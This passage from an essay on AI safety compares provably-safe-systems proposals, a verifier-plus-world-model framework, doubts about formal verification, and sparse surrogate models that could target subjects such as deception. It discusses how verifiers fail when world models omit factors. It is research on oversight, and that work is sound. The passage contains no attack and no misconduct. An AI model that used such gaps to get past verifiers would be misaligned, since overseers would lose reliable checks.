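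The comparison matters more if people want guarantees about powerful AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that these systems should come with proofs that they meet human-written requirements. They want networks to do the learning, and automated interpretability to convert what the networks learned into code that software can verify. Developers could then train without restrictions and make the model readable only once, during conversion. The attempt to replace layers of a small Qwen model with formulas recovered little of what even one layer contributed, so this approach is still far from working.

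*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires less to be readable. Its framework has a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks an AI system's output against both. The AI system itself can remain opaque. If a network plans a drone's route, for example, the verifier would use the world model to calculate the risk of a collision and reject any route whose risk exceeds the specified limit, without information about how the network chose it. The world model can be anything from an unexamined network to code that people have checked line by line. Systems that write world models as code, such as WorldCoder, are an early step toward checked code.

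This makes competition easier, because the planner is as capable as any other, but the world model still has to cover whatever the planner's actions can affect. If a readable model leaves out gusts of wind, routes that are unsafe in a storm would be approved. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can model or measure the physical world precisely enough for strong proofs about it. If he is right, a system held to such proofs would either lose useful options or rely on guarantees that hold only inside the model.

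Gao and colleagues suggest that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit both routes. As a less ambitious alternative, they train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators at every layer meant to make the two interchangeable. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the latter became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. To save computation, they suggest building a sparse model for only one narrow subject, such as deception. That model would again be a surrogate, with the same doubts about its fidelity on rare inputs.
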